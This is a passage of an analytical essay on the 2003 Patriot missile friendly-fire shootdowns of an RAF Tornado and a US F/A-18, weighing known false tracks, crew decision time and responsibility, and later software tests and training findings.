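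According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the kind of error that later killed the Tornado's crew, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor told operators about it in training. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes this passage.

Hawley supports the claim only in general terms, giving no dates or error rates for the tracks misclassified in operational tests. He adds that software upgrades did not fully fix the causes. He spreads the responsibility, saying that the developers showed little urgency about the problem and that the Army's air defence community went along with them after 1991. He also says users may have been told about the errors but, if so, did little about them.

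### False missiles in Jordan and Kuwait

By February 2003 Patriot crews had more immediate evidence of trouble. Riggs witnessed a near miss with a Navy F-18 at Camp Virginia in Kuwait. Soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee shouted "Don't shoot!" Weeks before the invasion, soldiers and at least one Raytheon employee had apparently seen Patriot mistake an F-18 for a ballistic missile, as it did on the night White died. Riggs does not explain how the employee knew the symbol was wrong. The ground rules for reporters travelling with the Army prevented him from publishing the story at the time.

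Commanders and soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false tracks before operating in Kuwait. One battalion officer wrote daily reports about the tracks and said the reports were going to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, confronted a Raytheon representative and demanded to know what was wrong.

Raytheon's trainer at the site could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. Uncertainty continued into the war. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier from its engagement control station said he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

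The Army had less excuse than Raytheon, because it could warn people about the false tracks without knowing what caused them. Raytheon's staff knew about the tracks but could not explain them, which is different from leaving a known repair undone. The company was also dealing with another fault. The Arms Control Association reports that Patriot radars regularly malfunctioned in the harsh conditions until two days before the invasion, and that Raytheon sent engineers to get them working.

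The Army failed to share warnings of false missile tracks even among its own units. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org found a set of Army slides on the Fort Bliss website in November 2003 and copied them before the Army took them down. According to the slides, as Riggs quotes them, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the information had not reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it across the region could have "minimized" the problem. In its September 2003 paper, the Army admitted more broadly that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told one another about the anomalies they were seeing. Both documents seem to come from the same review at Fort Bliss, so they probably amount to a single admission.

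It is hard to say how much the warning from Jordan would have helped. The battalion that later shot down the F/A-18 had already discovered false tracks. Its soldiers might have learned from the warning that the fault was not limited to their own equipment, and the word "minimized" suggests that the battery in Jordan had found a useful way to handle it. But a general warning might not have made them doubt a track that looked different from the false ones.

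The Army also failed to warn the people at risk. White's father, Dennis, told Riggs that pilots heard nothing about the problem until a Patriot had shot down the Tornado. He believed the Army should have told the Navy and the Air Force about the dangers and how to avoid them. Air commanders who knew about the false tracks could have asked for tighter control of the batteries or kept more aircraft away from them.

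### The charge of negligence

Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, told CBS News that if the missiles in the tests he oversaw from 1994 to 2001 had been real, crews would have shot down friendly planes. He believed the people running the Patriot programme knew this but put hitting targets first and gave friendly fire less money and attention. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* cites a remark by Coyle in the trade publication Inside Defense that the Pentagon had not given IFF the importance it gave expensive, highly visible programmes.

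The Pentagon's spending fits this argument. According to Government Executive, it had put $3 billion since 1991 into Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. Three weeks after the F/A-18 was lost, Coyle told Boese that Patriot's radar was excellent and should be able to distinguish an aircraft from a missile, but he was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly. The RAF board's finding about the criteria later supported his doubt in the Tornado's case. The radar could follow the Tornado's descent, but the software wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile.

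Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, blames the incentives in weapons programmes. He told CBS News that people play up good news to get the programmes through their evaluations and plan to fix the problems later. In his view, nobody gets promoted for reporting bad news. He said the Army reacted angrily to his findings and insisted that it would deal with Patriot's problems through normal product improvement and that publicity would only help the enemy.

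Cirincione also said that "the very things we warned about came to pass". This is only partly fair. His best-known finding was that Patriot had hit very few Iraqi missiles, perhaps two to four out of 44, which is a different fault from hitting friendly aircraft. But CBS News also reports that some interceptors in 1991 were fired at missiles that did not exist. If the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 was firing at a false track, as Hawley came to believe, then that fault had already appeared in 1991.

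Cirincione told the Los Angeles Times that after the Tornado was lost, the Army should have stood Patriot down until it knew why the system was shooting down planes. This would have saved White, but Iraq was still firing missiles, and the Army expected some of them to carry chemical weapons. Few commanders would have left thousands of soldiers undefended throughout an investigation.

Coyle made the less drastic suggestion of tightening the rules of engagement. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when Iraq's air force was grounded. According to published reports cited by UPI, Patriots operated in 1991 under "weapons hold", which allowed a crew to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, and they did not fire on any allied aircraft. Riggs writes that Patriots in 2003 were on "weapons free", which let a battalion launch without higher approval.

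The older rule would probably not have prevented either shootdown, though. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, and the F/A-18 near Karbala looked like a missile heading for the battery itself. To protect aircraft that appeared on the screen as missiles, the Army would have had to restrict fire at missile symbols too, which would have weakened Patriot's defence against real missiles.

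Theodore Postol made the most serious accusation, telling Riggs that the Army's Patriot organisation had a long history of failing to fix problems or admit to them, and that its knowledge of the false tracks "raises questions of negligence". Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and by March 2003 the Army could foresee that a crew might fire at a missile that wasn't there.

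It is less clear whether the Army took reasonable care. Officers had reported the false tracks and pressed Raytheon for answers. But Government Executive reported that, a few months after the invasion, an Army briefing on the lessons of the war recommended that crews operate Patriot manually rather than in automatic mode. Commanders could have ordered this before the war without any new equipment, though crews would have reacted more slowly to ballistic missiles. No public document shows that anyone in authority weighed that risk against the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft before the invasion.

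### Ding's theory of software development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers an explanation of how a military can send soldiers to war with a system it knows is faulty. Scholars of accidents have mostly relied on two theories. One, normal accidents theory, is that accidents are unavoidable in very complex, fast-reacting systems because small faults combine in unexpected ways before anyone can intervene. The other, based on studies of "high reliability organisations", is that experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent accidents. Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service, although many of the decisions that affect safety are made years earlier.

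Ding's alternative, software development lifecycle theory, begins with the contract. In the "waterfall" process, which Hawley also criticises, officials fix the requirements, a contractor writes the software, and soldiers try it only near the end. Ding argues that this process causes accidents in three ways: the controls are confusing, designers do not foresee how soldiers will use the system, and hazards found in testing remain because it is too late to redesign.

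He drew examples from Patriot's history before 2003. Hawley told him that the controls on an early version were so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on them. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded them anyway. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

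Ding thinks the same process produced the 2003 shootdowns. Like Hawley, he argues that designers left operators to deal with whatever the system could not handle, and he adds that nobody tested whether operators could do this until the basic design was settled. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the system. He suggests that earlier feedback from soldiers might have shown designers the need for targeting software that the Army could adapt to a particular enemy's missiles. The RAF board thought the battery that shot down the Tornado had lacked something very similar.

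The theory explains less well why the faults lasted. In a waterfall process, test results can arrive too late to change the upgrade being tested, but Patriot's friendly-fire problems appeared in exercises from 1988 to 2002, and the Army upgraded the system repeatedly in that period. Each new upgrade could have started from the failures of the last. Coyle's explanation, that friendly fire was a low priority, fits this pattern better. Ding also relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so his article adds little independent evidence.

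Ding may concede too much on the F/A-18. He treats the false tracks as the part of the story that normal accidents theory explains best, because they came from a relatively unpredictable interaction between radars. The interaction may have been unpredictable to the engineers who designed the radar, but crews had been watching false tracks for weeks by the time of the invasion.

### Whether the IFF failure was Raytheon's

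Ding also writes that the Defense Science Board found poor performance in IFF technology "developed by Raytheon". The Board's public summary criticises "our combat identification capability embodied in the Mode IV IFF system" but does not attribute that system to any company. Raytheon is named only in an appendix listing organisations that briefed the Board, for a December 2003 presentation on Patriot's performance.

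Other details in the Defense Science Board summary suggest that the problem extended beyond a single manufacturer. The Board described combat identification as one of two shortfalls that went beyond Patriot. It spent a day on IFF in February 2004, with speakers from Navy aviation organisations, the National Security Agency and the Center for Naval Analyses. The Board's full report is classified and may contain more about Raytheon, which, as the main contractor, may have been responsible for making IFF work inside Patriot. But the public summary does not support Ding's attribution, and in the Tornado's case the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked while the aircraft's did not.

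The Board's separate criticism that Patriot's software and displays were poorly suited to the war in Iraq is a stronger basis for blaming Raytheon. But the Board does not name the company in that criticism, and the Army had agreed to the design.

### The replies from the Army and Raytheon

The Army answered its critics mainly by citing Patriot's record against missiles. In its December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the Army said that Patriot had intercepted all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged and had undoubtedly saved many lives. According to the Arms Control Association, Colonel Charles Anderson, chief of staff of the command in charge of Patriot, wrote that critics' concerns over the system's lethality "should be forever silenced".

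Patriot's record of nine interceptions out of nine is a good answer to the complaint that it could not hit missiles in 1991, but not to the complaint about friendly aircraft. A system that too readily classifies aircraft as missiles may also do very well against real missiles.

The Army's tests also did not fully support its confidence before the war. Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who led the command that deployed the batteries, told Riggs that numerous test shots had made him comfortable with the new PAC-3 missile. The Los Angeles Times reported that the PAC-3 had undergone only four operational tests, in which two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow and four missed or failed to launch. Better results would still have shown only that the missile could hit the target the crew chose, not whether that target was an enemy.

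The December 2004 statement expressed regret for the three deaths and said that improvements were under way in hardware, software and procedures, including software for better "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects". It did not mention the pre-war exercises or the false tracks. The Army had been more candid in its internal papers, where it admitted that units had not shared their warnings and that training and poor connections between systems might have contributed to the friendly fire.

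Raytheon said very little. It would not comment to UPI in April 2003, and ten months later it referred Riggs's questions about Patriot's performance to the Army. It also declined to appear on camera for CBS News or be interviewed by MIT Technology Review. Contractors have legal and security reasons not to discuss a weapon under investigation, so Raytheon's silence is not evidence that it had something to hide.

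Tim Carey, the Raytheon vice president in charge of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that in heavy fighting both operators would see the same display and confirm targets together. This safeguard helps if one operator misreads the screen, but not if the computer has put the wrong symbol on both screens.

### What anyone knew about the two faults

RAF investigators discovered the Tornado's transponder fault only after the accident, so it was not a known defect. The battalion knew that the battery lacked its communications equipment, and if Scharre is right, the Army knew from tests that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. But no public evidence shows that anyone had compared Patriot's criteria for identifying those missiles with the way jets descended into Ali Al Salem. That comparison would have required the people who understood Patriot's software to talk to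 the people who planned the routes.

Whether a known defect caused the F/A-18 shootdown depends on what the radar was tracking. If it was White's jet, the near miss at Camp Virginia was an almost exact precedent, and the Army and Raytheon had several weeks to act on it. If it was a false track, crews, commanders and Raytheon all knew about such tracks, but nobody seems to have known the cause. The command that deployed the batteries later suggested in a history that interference among the many electronic systems on the battlefield could have contributed. Raytheon could not have repaired the fault before the war began without understanding it, but the Army could still have warned pilots and restricted automatic fire.

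In the last step on the night of 2 April, an order to ready the launchers also fired them, which is not known to have happened in the tests. Hawley later said the practice that made this possible was at most ten days old when White was killed.

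## Whether the crews could have decided otherwise

Patriot's defects alone do not determine who was to blame, because a crew with a faulty system may still have a real choice. An Army board reportedly recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. A reprimand makes sense only if that officer could have acted differently with the information available at the time. Critics of the Army's training and of Patriot's design argue that the soldiers had little chance of deciding differently.

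### How long the Tornado battery had

Published accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence and The Cove both give about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that the crew had less than ten seconds. The Cove also reports that three minutes passed between the computer's classification of the Tornado and the aircraft's destruction.

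The three-minute and one-minute figures measure different things. Three minutes would cover noticing the symbol, challenging the aircraft for an IFF reply, deciding, launching and waiting for the missile to arrive, and the decision could have taken one minute of that. But The Cove gives no source for the three-minute figure, which is hard to reconcile with the Tornado's flight. According to the Ministry of Defence, the aircraft met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent, and the Patriot hit it just after it started down. A jet losing 5,000 feet a minute would drop 15,000 feet in three minutes. Either the computer classified the Tornado before the descent began, or the interval was shorter than three minutes.

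Hawley gives the ten-second figure in a sentence about how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles, although the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. He cites no source and does not say when the ten seconds began. He had read documents from the boards of inquiry, so he may have meant something specific, such as the time left after the crew had finished its checks. Still, the RAF board had witness statements from American personnel, and its figure is specifically for how long the crew had.

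*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026) applies the ten-second figure to the whole engagement, giving the Patriot operator less than ten seconds "from target detection to kinetic contact". The article is from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants a minimum five-second delay before many automated weapons can fire. Its figure is almost certainly wrong, because the crew had to challenge the aircraft, decide and launch, and the missile then had to climb to nearly 18,000 feet. The article also cites research showing that drivers taking back control from automated cars need about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of the situation and learn little more after about seven. By that standard, a minute is long enough to understand what is happening, provided the necessary information is available.

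A minute also gave the crew time to delay firing. The RAF board thought that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, so they didn't need to work out what the track was. But they had no way of knowing that the label was about to change, and if the missile had been real, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting. The board's published summary does not say how much longer they would have had to wait.

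More time does not guarantee a better decision. When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar screen, according to *Machine Failing*. He was far senior to anyone in a Patriot battery's control station, and the airliner was on a normal commercial route with a working transponder.

There is no comparable published figure for the F/A-18. CBS News reported that an operator facing a ballistic missile symbol has "just seconds" to override the machine, but that describes Patriot in general. Riggs's sources said only a few seconds remained before the predicted impact.

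### What the crews could see and ask

The two batteries had very different information. Most of the evidence about the Tornado comes from the Ministry of Defence, and most of the evidence about the F/A-18 comes from the unnamed soldiers who spoke to Riggs. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) is the source on whether a person had to approve the launch.

| | Battery that fired on the Tornado | Battery that fired on the F/A-18 |
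|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery | Ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery |
| IFF | No reply in Mode 4, and no Mode 1 codes in the system | Riggs's sources mention no check |
| Friendly aircraft | No picture beyond its own radar | Clearly visible on the radar |
| Outside opinion | Slow radio relay through a neighbouring battery | The command post and another battery had the same missile |
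| Speed and other flight data | In the computer, but no public account says whether the crew looked | Available by pressing a tab, but the missiles left first |
| Human approval | Needed for each launch | Not needed once a launcher was ready |

According to an article in The Cove, the officer in charge of the Tornado engagement had no additional information and relied solely on the system's recommendation. But by the same account, the computer was analysing the aircraft's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The officer could in principle have used those numbers to question the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile. This would have been difficult because the criteria covered so many kinds of missile that the Tornado's flight fell within them. To spot the error, the officer would have needed to know which missiles Iraq had and how they flew, but the crew's training had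 concentrated on generic threats.

Scharre argues that the Tornado was shot down because three independent failures coincided: the computer misidentified it, the IFF reply was missing, and the operator accepted the computer's result. He thinks the crew could have coped with any one or two of these. Calling the failures independent overstates the crew's protection, because a single failed transponder made all three more likely.

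The F/A-18 battery seemed to have more evidence, but much of it came from the same track. A Patriot presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) lists what a tactical control officer verifies before firing on a missile: that there was a launch, where the missile is expected to land, and whether the target answers an IFF challenge. The computer calculated both the launch point and the impact point from the track, so an error in the track would make both wrong even though they were consistent with each other.

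According to the presentation, other sensors, including AWACS aircraft, generally help to detect a launch. Riggs describes corroboration only from Patriot units, so the track's speed was the most useful thing left to check. Riggs puts an Iraqi missile's top speed at three times the speed of sound, much faster than a fighter returning to a carrier would fly. Checking the speed would have exposed the mistake if the radar was tracking White's jet, but perhaps not if the track was false.

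The soldiers in the forward battery may never have made a decision to fire. In Hawley's account, they were ordered to bring their launchers to ready, and the system then fired automatically. Refusing would have meant disobeying what sounded like an order to prepare. The director had an earlier choice, which was whether to look at the flight data before giving that order. The soldiers and the director could still have stopped the missiles in flight, but only if something in those few seconds had made them doubt a target that everybody on the network was reporting.

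Practice might have made it easier for the crews to decide otherwise. In Scharre's book *Army of None*, a Navy crew demonstrates the Aegis air defence system in a simulator, with a sailor's hand on a key that disables the weapons. On the captain's order, the crew also destroys one of its own missiles after launch. The captain had 18 years' experience when he took command of his ship, whereas the person who decided to fire on the Tornado was, according to the book, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

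### McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado

McCarthy studied the Tornado's loss using STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process). Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the method, supervised the thesis. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of parts breaking. Everyone who controls part of a system, from a soldier to a headquarters, works from a model of what they are controlling, and accidents most often happen when that model is wrong.

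McCarthy began with the hazards: a friendly aircraft within range of a battery, a failure to identify it, and an engagement. McCarthy then defined the safeguards that should have prevented them, such as a second way of identifying aircraft and a way of stopping a missile after launch, and examined seven groups, from the Patriot crew and the airmen up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. For each group, the thesis describes which safeguards were missing, what its members believed, and why they acted as they did.

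McCarthy writes that the Patriot crew had the most direct control over the events. But the failures listed at the crew level are the missing Mode 1 codes, the missing data link and the broad classification criteria, not the decision to fire. The crew mistakenly believed that they were shooting at an anti-radiation missile and that Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft.

McCarthy concludes that, well before the last minute, the battalion could have used the radio relay to tell the battery to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and that the crew could then have entered the new values by hand. If this is right, the crew could have corrected the fault that misled them, but nobody had told them to. McCarthy cites no source for the claim that a crew could change these values.

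McCarthy also recommends training crews to classify targets from their flight characteristics, independently of the computer, and to override it when it is wrong. The thesis does not test whether a crew could do this within one minute with one source of identification.

The thesis is weaker evidence on blame than on causes. McCarthy took the facts of the accident from the Ministry of Defence and Defense Science Board summaries and did not interview the soldiers. The thesis also uses Leveson's approach, which assumes that operator error is a product of the operator's environment and treats blame as "the enemy of safety". That made it unlikely to find the lieutenant at fault.

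### The battery that held fire

The strongest evidence that individuals could choose is that Alpha Battery did not fire when the second F/A-18 also appeared as a missile. Alpha was about 100 miles south of Echo Battery, which had fired on White. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers instead waited to examine the track's flight data more closely.

The next day, Echo's own radar showed symbols for 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to fire without it. Its officers did not trust the system and took no action. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft.

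In these two episodes, Alpha's officers reportedly delayed even under orders, though they served in the same Army and used the same kind of equipment. Their actions count against the view that training had left Patriot soldiers unable to question the computer. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override Patriot's classifications, but Alpha seems to have had enough of both.

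But Alpha's situation was easier. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound takes more than two and a half minutes to cover 100 miles, so a battery that far to the rear could have had much longer to look at the data. Echo's screen had also shown Echo's own position as the predicted point of impact, whereas Riggs reports no predicted impact point for the track that Alpha saw.

It is also unclear what Alpha's officers refused to do. Riggs says Alpha was ordered to launch, but that Echo was ordered to bring its launchers up. If Alpha received the same order as Echo and was also in automatic mode, its officers may have prevented a launch by delaying a step they thought was only preparation. That would not show that they had judged the danger better than Echo's crew.

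Echo showed restraint the next day in different circumstances. By then its officers had probably heard that an American jet was missing. They had not learned the same lesson from the Tornado, because the battery was first told that the dead airmen were at fault. Losing contact with the command post may even have helped them, since nobody was confirming the symbols or ordering them to act.

Fifteen missiles at once were also less believable than one. Boese reported Central Command's count that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and left six alone because of where they were going to land, a total of 15 for the whole war. But the officers could not have known that total on 3 April, and intelligence briefings had predicted heavy missile attacks around Karbala, so holding fire was still a risk.

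Both stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources, and there is no recorded radar data to check them against. If the stories are accurate, Patriot officers could override the computer when they had time to look or a recent reason for doubt. Echo's crew had little time to look and little recent reason for doubt on the night they fired.

### How many missile symbols were really aircraft

Another reason for doubt applied to every track. Iraq fired very few missiles while the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a large share of missile alarms can be false even if the computer almost always identifies aircraft correctly.

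Suppose the system detects all nine real missiles and misclassifies one sortie in 5,000 as a missile. It classifies 99.98 per cent of sorties correctly, but over 41,000 sorties it makes about eight mistakes, so about eight of the 17 missile symbols the crews see are friendly aircraft. If it misclassifies one sortie in 1,000, about 41 of the 50 missile symbols are friendly aircraft.

If *N* is the number of sorties, *f* the fraction the system misreads and *M* the number of real missiles, the share of missile symbols that are really aircraft is *Nf* / (*Nf* + *M*). Most missile symbols are therefore friendly aircraft whenever *f* exceeds *M*/*N*, which here is one misreading in about 4,600 sorties.

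These error rates are invented, since no public source gives Patriot's real rate. The shares also depend on which missiles are counted. Including the six that the batteries left alone raises the number of real missiles to 15 and lowers the shares to about 8 in 23 and 41 in 56. The illustration also leaves out false tracks that did not come from misread aircraft. Riggs writes that there were hundreds of false missile tracks, which would have far outnumbered the real missiles.

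The symbol that appeared before the Tornado's loss was even less likely to represent a real anti-radiation missile, because Iraq had no aircraft in the air to launch one. The lieutenant could not have been certain of that, but Coyle told the Los Angeles Times that any aircraft over Iraq was "either ours or British", and that was a reasonable initial assumption for anyone watching the screen.

The same reasoning is less decisive for the F/A-18. According to Riggs's sources, this symbol did not resemble any false track seen before, so the relevant error rate is that for highly credible symbols, which was presumably lower. The crew also had specific warnings about missile attacks in that area. Even if a symbol had only an even chance of being real, holding fire would not clearly have been right, because firing endangered at most two airmen in a fighter, while holding fire endangered an unknown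 number of soldiers under what might be a chemical warhead. Poor odds that the symbol was real were a better reason to spend a few more seconds on the flight data than to ignore the symbol.

### Whether the crews had the means to reason this way

An army can work out in advance how likely a missile symbol is to be false, so that a lieutenant doesn't have to do it during an engagement. It can then train crews in a habit based on the result, such as checking the speed of any lone missile symbol when friendly aircraft are nearby. To do this, the army needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong, and it has to share that estimate with the crews.

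The Army had trained operators to trust the software, and according to the MIT presentation, Patriot simulators did not cover false targets. Hawley writes that the Army began teaching crews how to query the system's classifications after the shootdowns. A crew without that instruction could still have pressed the tab for flight data, but would have had less reason to think of it when a missile seemed to be seconds away.

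Some soldiers in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had learned from false tracks in Kuwait roughly how unreliable a missile symbol was. This may help explain why Alpha's officers wanted to see the flight data before they fired. No public account shows that the lieutenant who fired on the Tornado had any such experience, and no earlier shootdown in the war had served as a warning.

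## What was changed afterwards and whether the errors stopped

Later Patriot crews had an earlier shootdown as a warning, along with new rules, new software and revised training. If they still made the same errors, the cause was probably the system and the way the Army prepared people to run it, more than the soldiers on duty in 2003. If the errors had stopped, that would not have proved those soldiers were mainly at fault, because the reforms might have ended the errors.

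### The changes and the faults they addressed

| Change | Fault it addressed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force took over the authority to fire, even in self-defence | Rules that let a crew fire because of the computer's label | Hawley |
| Satellite radio at the battalion command post | Weak links to higher headquarters | Army statement, 2004 |
| Software to identify, classify and match tracks better | Aircraft labelled as missiles, and tracks that different systems did not match | Army statement, 2004 |
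| A fire coordination centre at the battalion command post | Two people in a van deciding with little information | Hawley |
| Training that includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to query the computer | Unquestioning trust in the system | Hawley |
| Changes to the Tornado's IFF warnings and checks | A transponder failure that the airmen could not detect | Ministry of Defence |

Hawley writes that after the loss of the F/A-18, Patriot units could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. That rule would have forbidden the Tornado engagement. It might not have saved the F/A-18, because in Hawley's account the tactical director did not realise that readying the launchers would fire them.

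A short-range ballistic missile may not leave enough time for approval, and Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. American batteries fired nothing more during the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The rest of the war therefore gives little evidence about whether crews had learned to question what their screens showed. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

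The new satellite radio gave the battalion command post voice and data links to the headquarters that identifies aircraft and authorises fire, according to *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. With such a link on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, the command post might have learned that an AWACS was tracking a friendly jet. The radio would have done little for the Tornado battery, which lacked a direct link to its own battalion.

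The fire coordination centre was a more ambitious change. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would replace the battery control station and battalion command post as the place where soldiers decide to fire. But the Army first had to show that the centre gave its staff the information to decide more accurately, and that they could decide fast enough against ballistic missiles.

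The Defense Science Board wanted a broader shift towards operator control, partly because it expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, and that Patriot would have to engage missiles and aircraft at the same time. It also expected Patriot to merge gradually into the new Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) by about 2015. Each MEADS battery would have three radars, covering the sky in all directions, and close links to other air defence systems. The Board thought these would give crews a good picture of what was around them.

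The United States ended its part in developing MEADS in 2013 and decided not to field it, according to that year's report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

### The 2006 test of the new software

The Army intended a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. Satellite Today's *Patriot Downs Two Target Missiles In Successful Test* (2006) reported that Raytheon described it as a mixture of improvements requested by users, planned upgrades and lessons from the Iraq war. The Army expanded the main test to include the fire coordination centre.

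Most of the test took place between August and November 2006. DOT&E's account for that year, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, describes four parts:

- trials at Fort Bliss in which a simulator fed targets to real Patriot equipment
- tests in Colorado of how well Patriot worked with other systems
- a period of sustained operations on a range at Fort Bliss
- three flight tests with live missiles, all of which apparently hit their targets

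Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that fratricides were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, badly matched tracks and lost network connections. He writes that many of the human errors of 2003 appeared again, "with similar results". The test took place more than three years after the two real shootdowns, and the soldiers were using software meant to prevent such errors.

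PDB-6 was intended to make the crews' decisions safer, but the Army's evaluators concluded that it demanded more from operators than the Army's training standard gave them. DOT&E reached a similar but narrower conclusion in its 2007 article, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It found that the software increased some operators' workload and that some Patriot operations required expertise above the training standard.

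Hawley is the only public source for the recurring fratricides, and he gives no number or rate. DOT&E's article does not mention them, but it reports that Patriot's ability to work with other air defence systems had improved markedly since a 2002 demonstration, so at least one of the reforms seems to have had some success.

The test was also poorly suited to reproducing what had happened in Iraq. The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time, whereas in the F/A-18 shootdown two batteries and their command post had reinforced one another's mistake. DOT&E asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF, which suggests that the simulated trials could not properly test missing or failed replies.

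After the test, the Army prepared a request to release the software to units on certain conditions. According to Hawley, the request contained "the usual 'all is well with the system' comments" and mostly left out the human errors and inadequate training. He says his team faced enormous pressure to support the release on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later.

He also says the Army's procedures made this easy. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme's managers must produce a "get well" plan before they can release the equipment, and an independent evaluator monitors their progress. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to answer.

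### What poorly prepared crews do to the evidence

The soldiers in the 2006 test may have made mistakes because they were badly prepared. Hawley's team watched them train from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and saw them complete the scheduled events without reaching the required level of performance. The training focused too little on air battles, the main subject of the test. It also had inadequate standards, unsuitable methods and poor feedback.

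Hawley writes that when test crews' skill is uncertain, nobody can cleanly separate the system's effects from the crew's. He borrows the term "hollow test" from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. A hollow test meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches the Army little about the system. Planners often respond to weak crews by scripting the tests more tightly, and he saw a great deal of this in 2006.

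The errors are therefore weak evidence that the new software or the fire coordination centre had failed, since a better-trained crew might have used both well. They are better evidence that the Army's training was inadequate, because these soldiers made them even after being prepared for a major test. They also count somewhat against blaming the 2003 crews, because different soldiers made similar errors after similar preparation.

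But the tests don't show that every crew would have fired on the Tornado or the F/A-18. A test is often harder than an ordinary shift, and the soldiers know that a mistake won't kill anyone. It is impossible to say whether they did better or worse than the crews in Iraq without knowing how many test engagements they handled correctly.

### Later tests

DOT&E's annual reports are a more independent but less specific record of the next decade. None of the findings below explicitly mentions friendly aircraft.

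The Army tried to check its corrections to the classification software in December 2007, but both targets failed shortly after launch. In a separate test, a Patriot battery tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile. The operator classified it correctly by hand, but the crew made procedural errors, according to DOT&E's 2008 article, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The Army corrected the errors and planned to confirm the fixes in the December flight tests. In 2017 DOT&E was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile.

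The closest public parallel to the 2003 errors came with the next software version, PDB-6.5. DOT&E's 2009 article, *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, reports that during ground tests in late 2008, Patriot misclassified targets, engaged some that it should not have, and failed to engage others that it should have. The article does not report how often this happened, or how much was due to the computer and how much to the operators. These were development tests, which are supposed to find faults before soldiers depend on the software.

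In May 2009 the Army checked 102 critical tasks for Patriot crews. It approved 19 as they stood, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the remaining 18. Crews might therefore have made errors even when they followed the Army's existing instructions.

DOT&E then reached much the same conclusion about training in test after test:

| Software | Main test | DOT&E's finding |
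|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006 | Some operations needed more expertise than the training standard gave |
| PDB-6.5 | 2009–10 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Training remained inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | 2016–17 | Training remained inadequate for complex engagements |

The PDB-6.5 test was a better check on how a battalion makes decisions because the Army had acquired a second simulator. DOT&E reported in 2010 that the battalion could now see a combined picture from two batteries. However, the Army had still not followed DOT&E's advice to make the simulators model IFF.

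Test crews were a problem again with PDB-7. The Army had moved many experienced operators to units about to deploy, which left the test unit with many beginners and a wide range of skill and probably made the results worse. But DOT&E had also found inadequate training in both earlier tests, and the loss of experienced operators resembles the turnover that Hawley describes in ordinary Patriot units.

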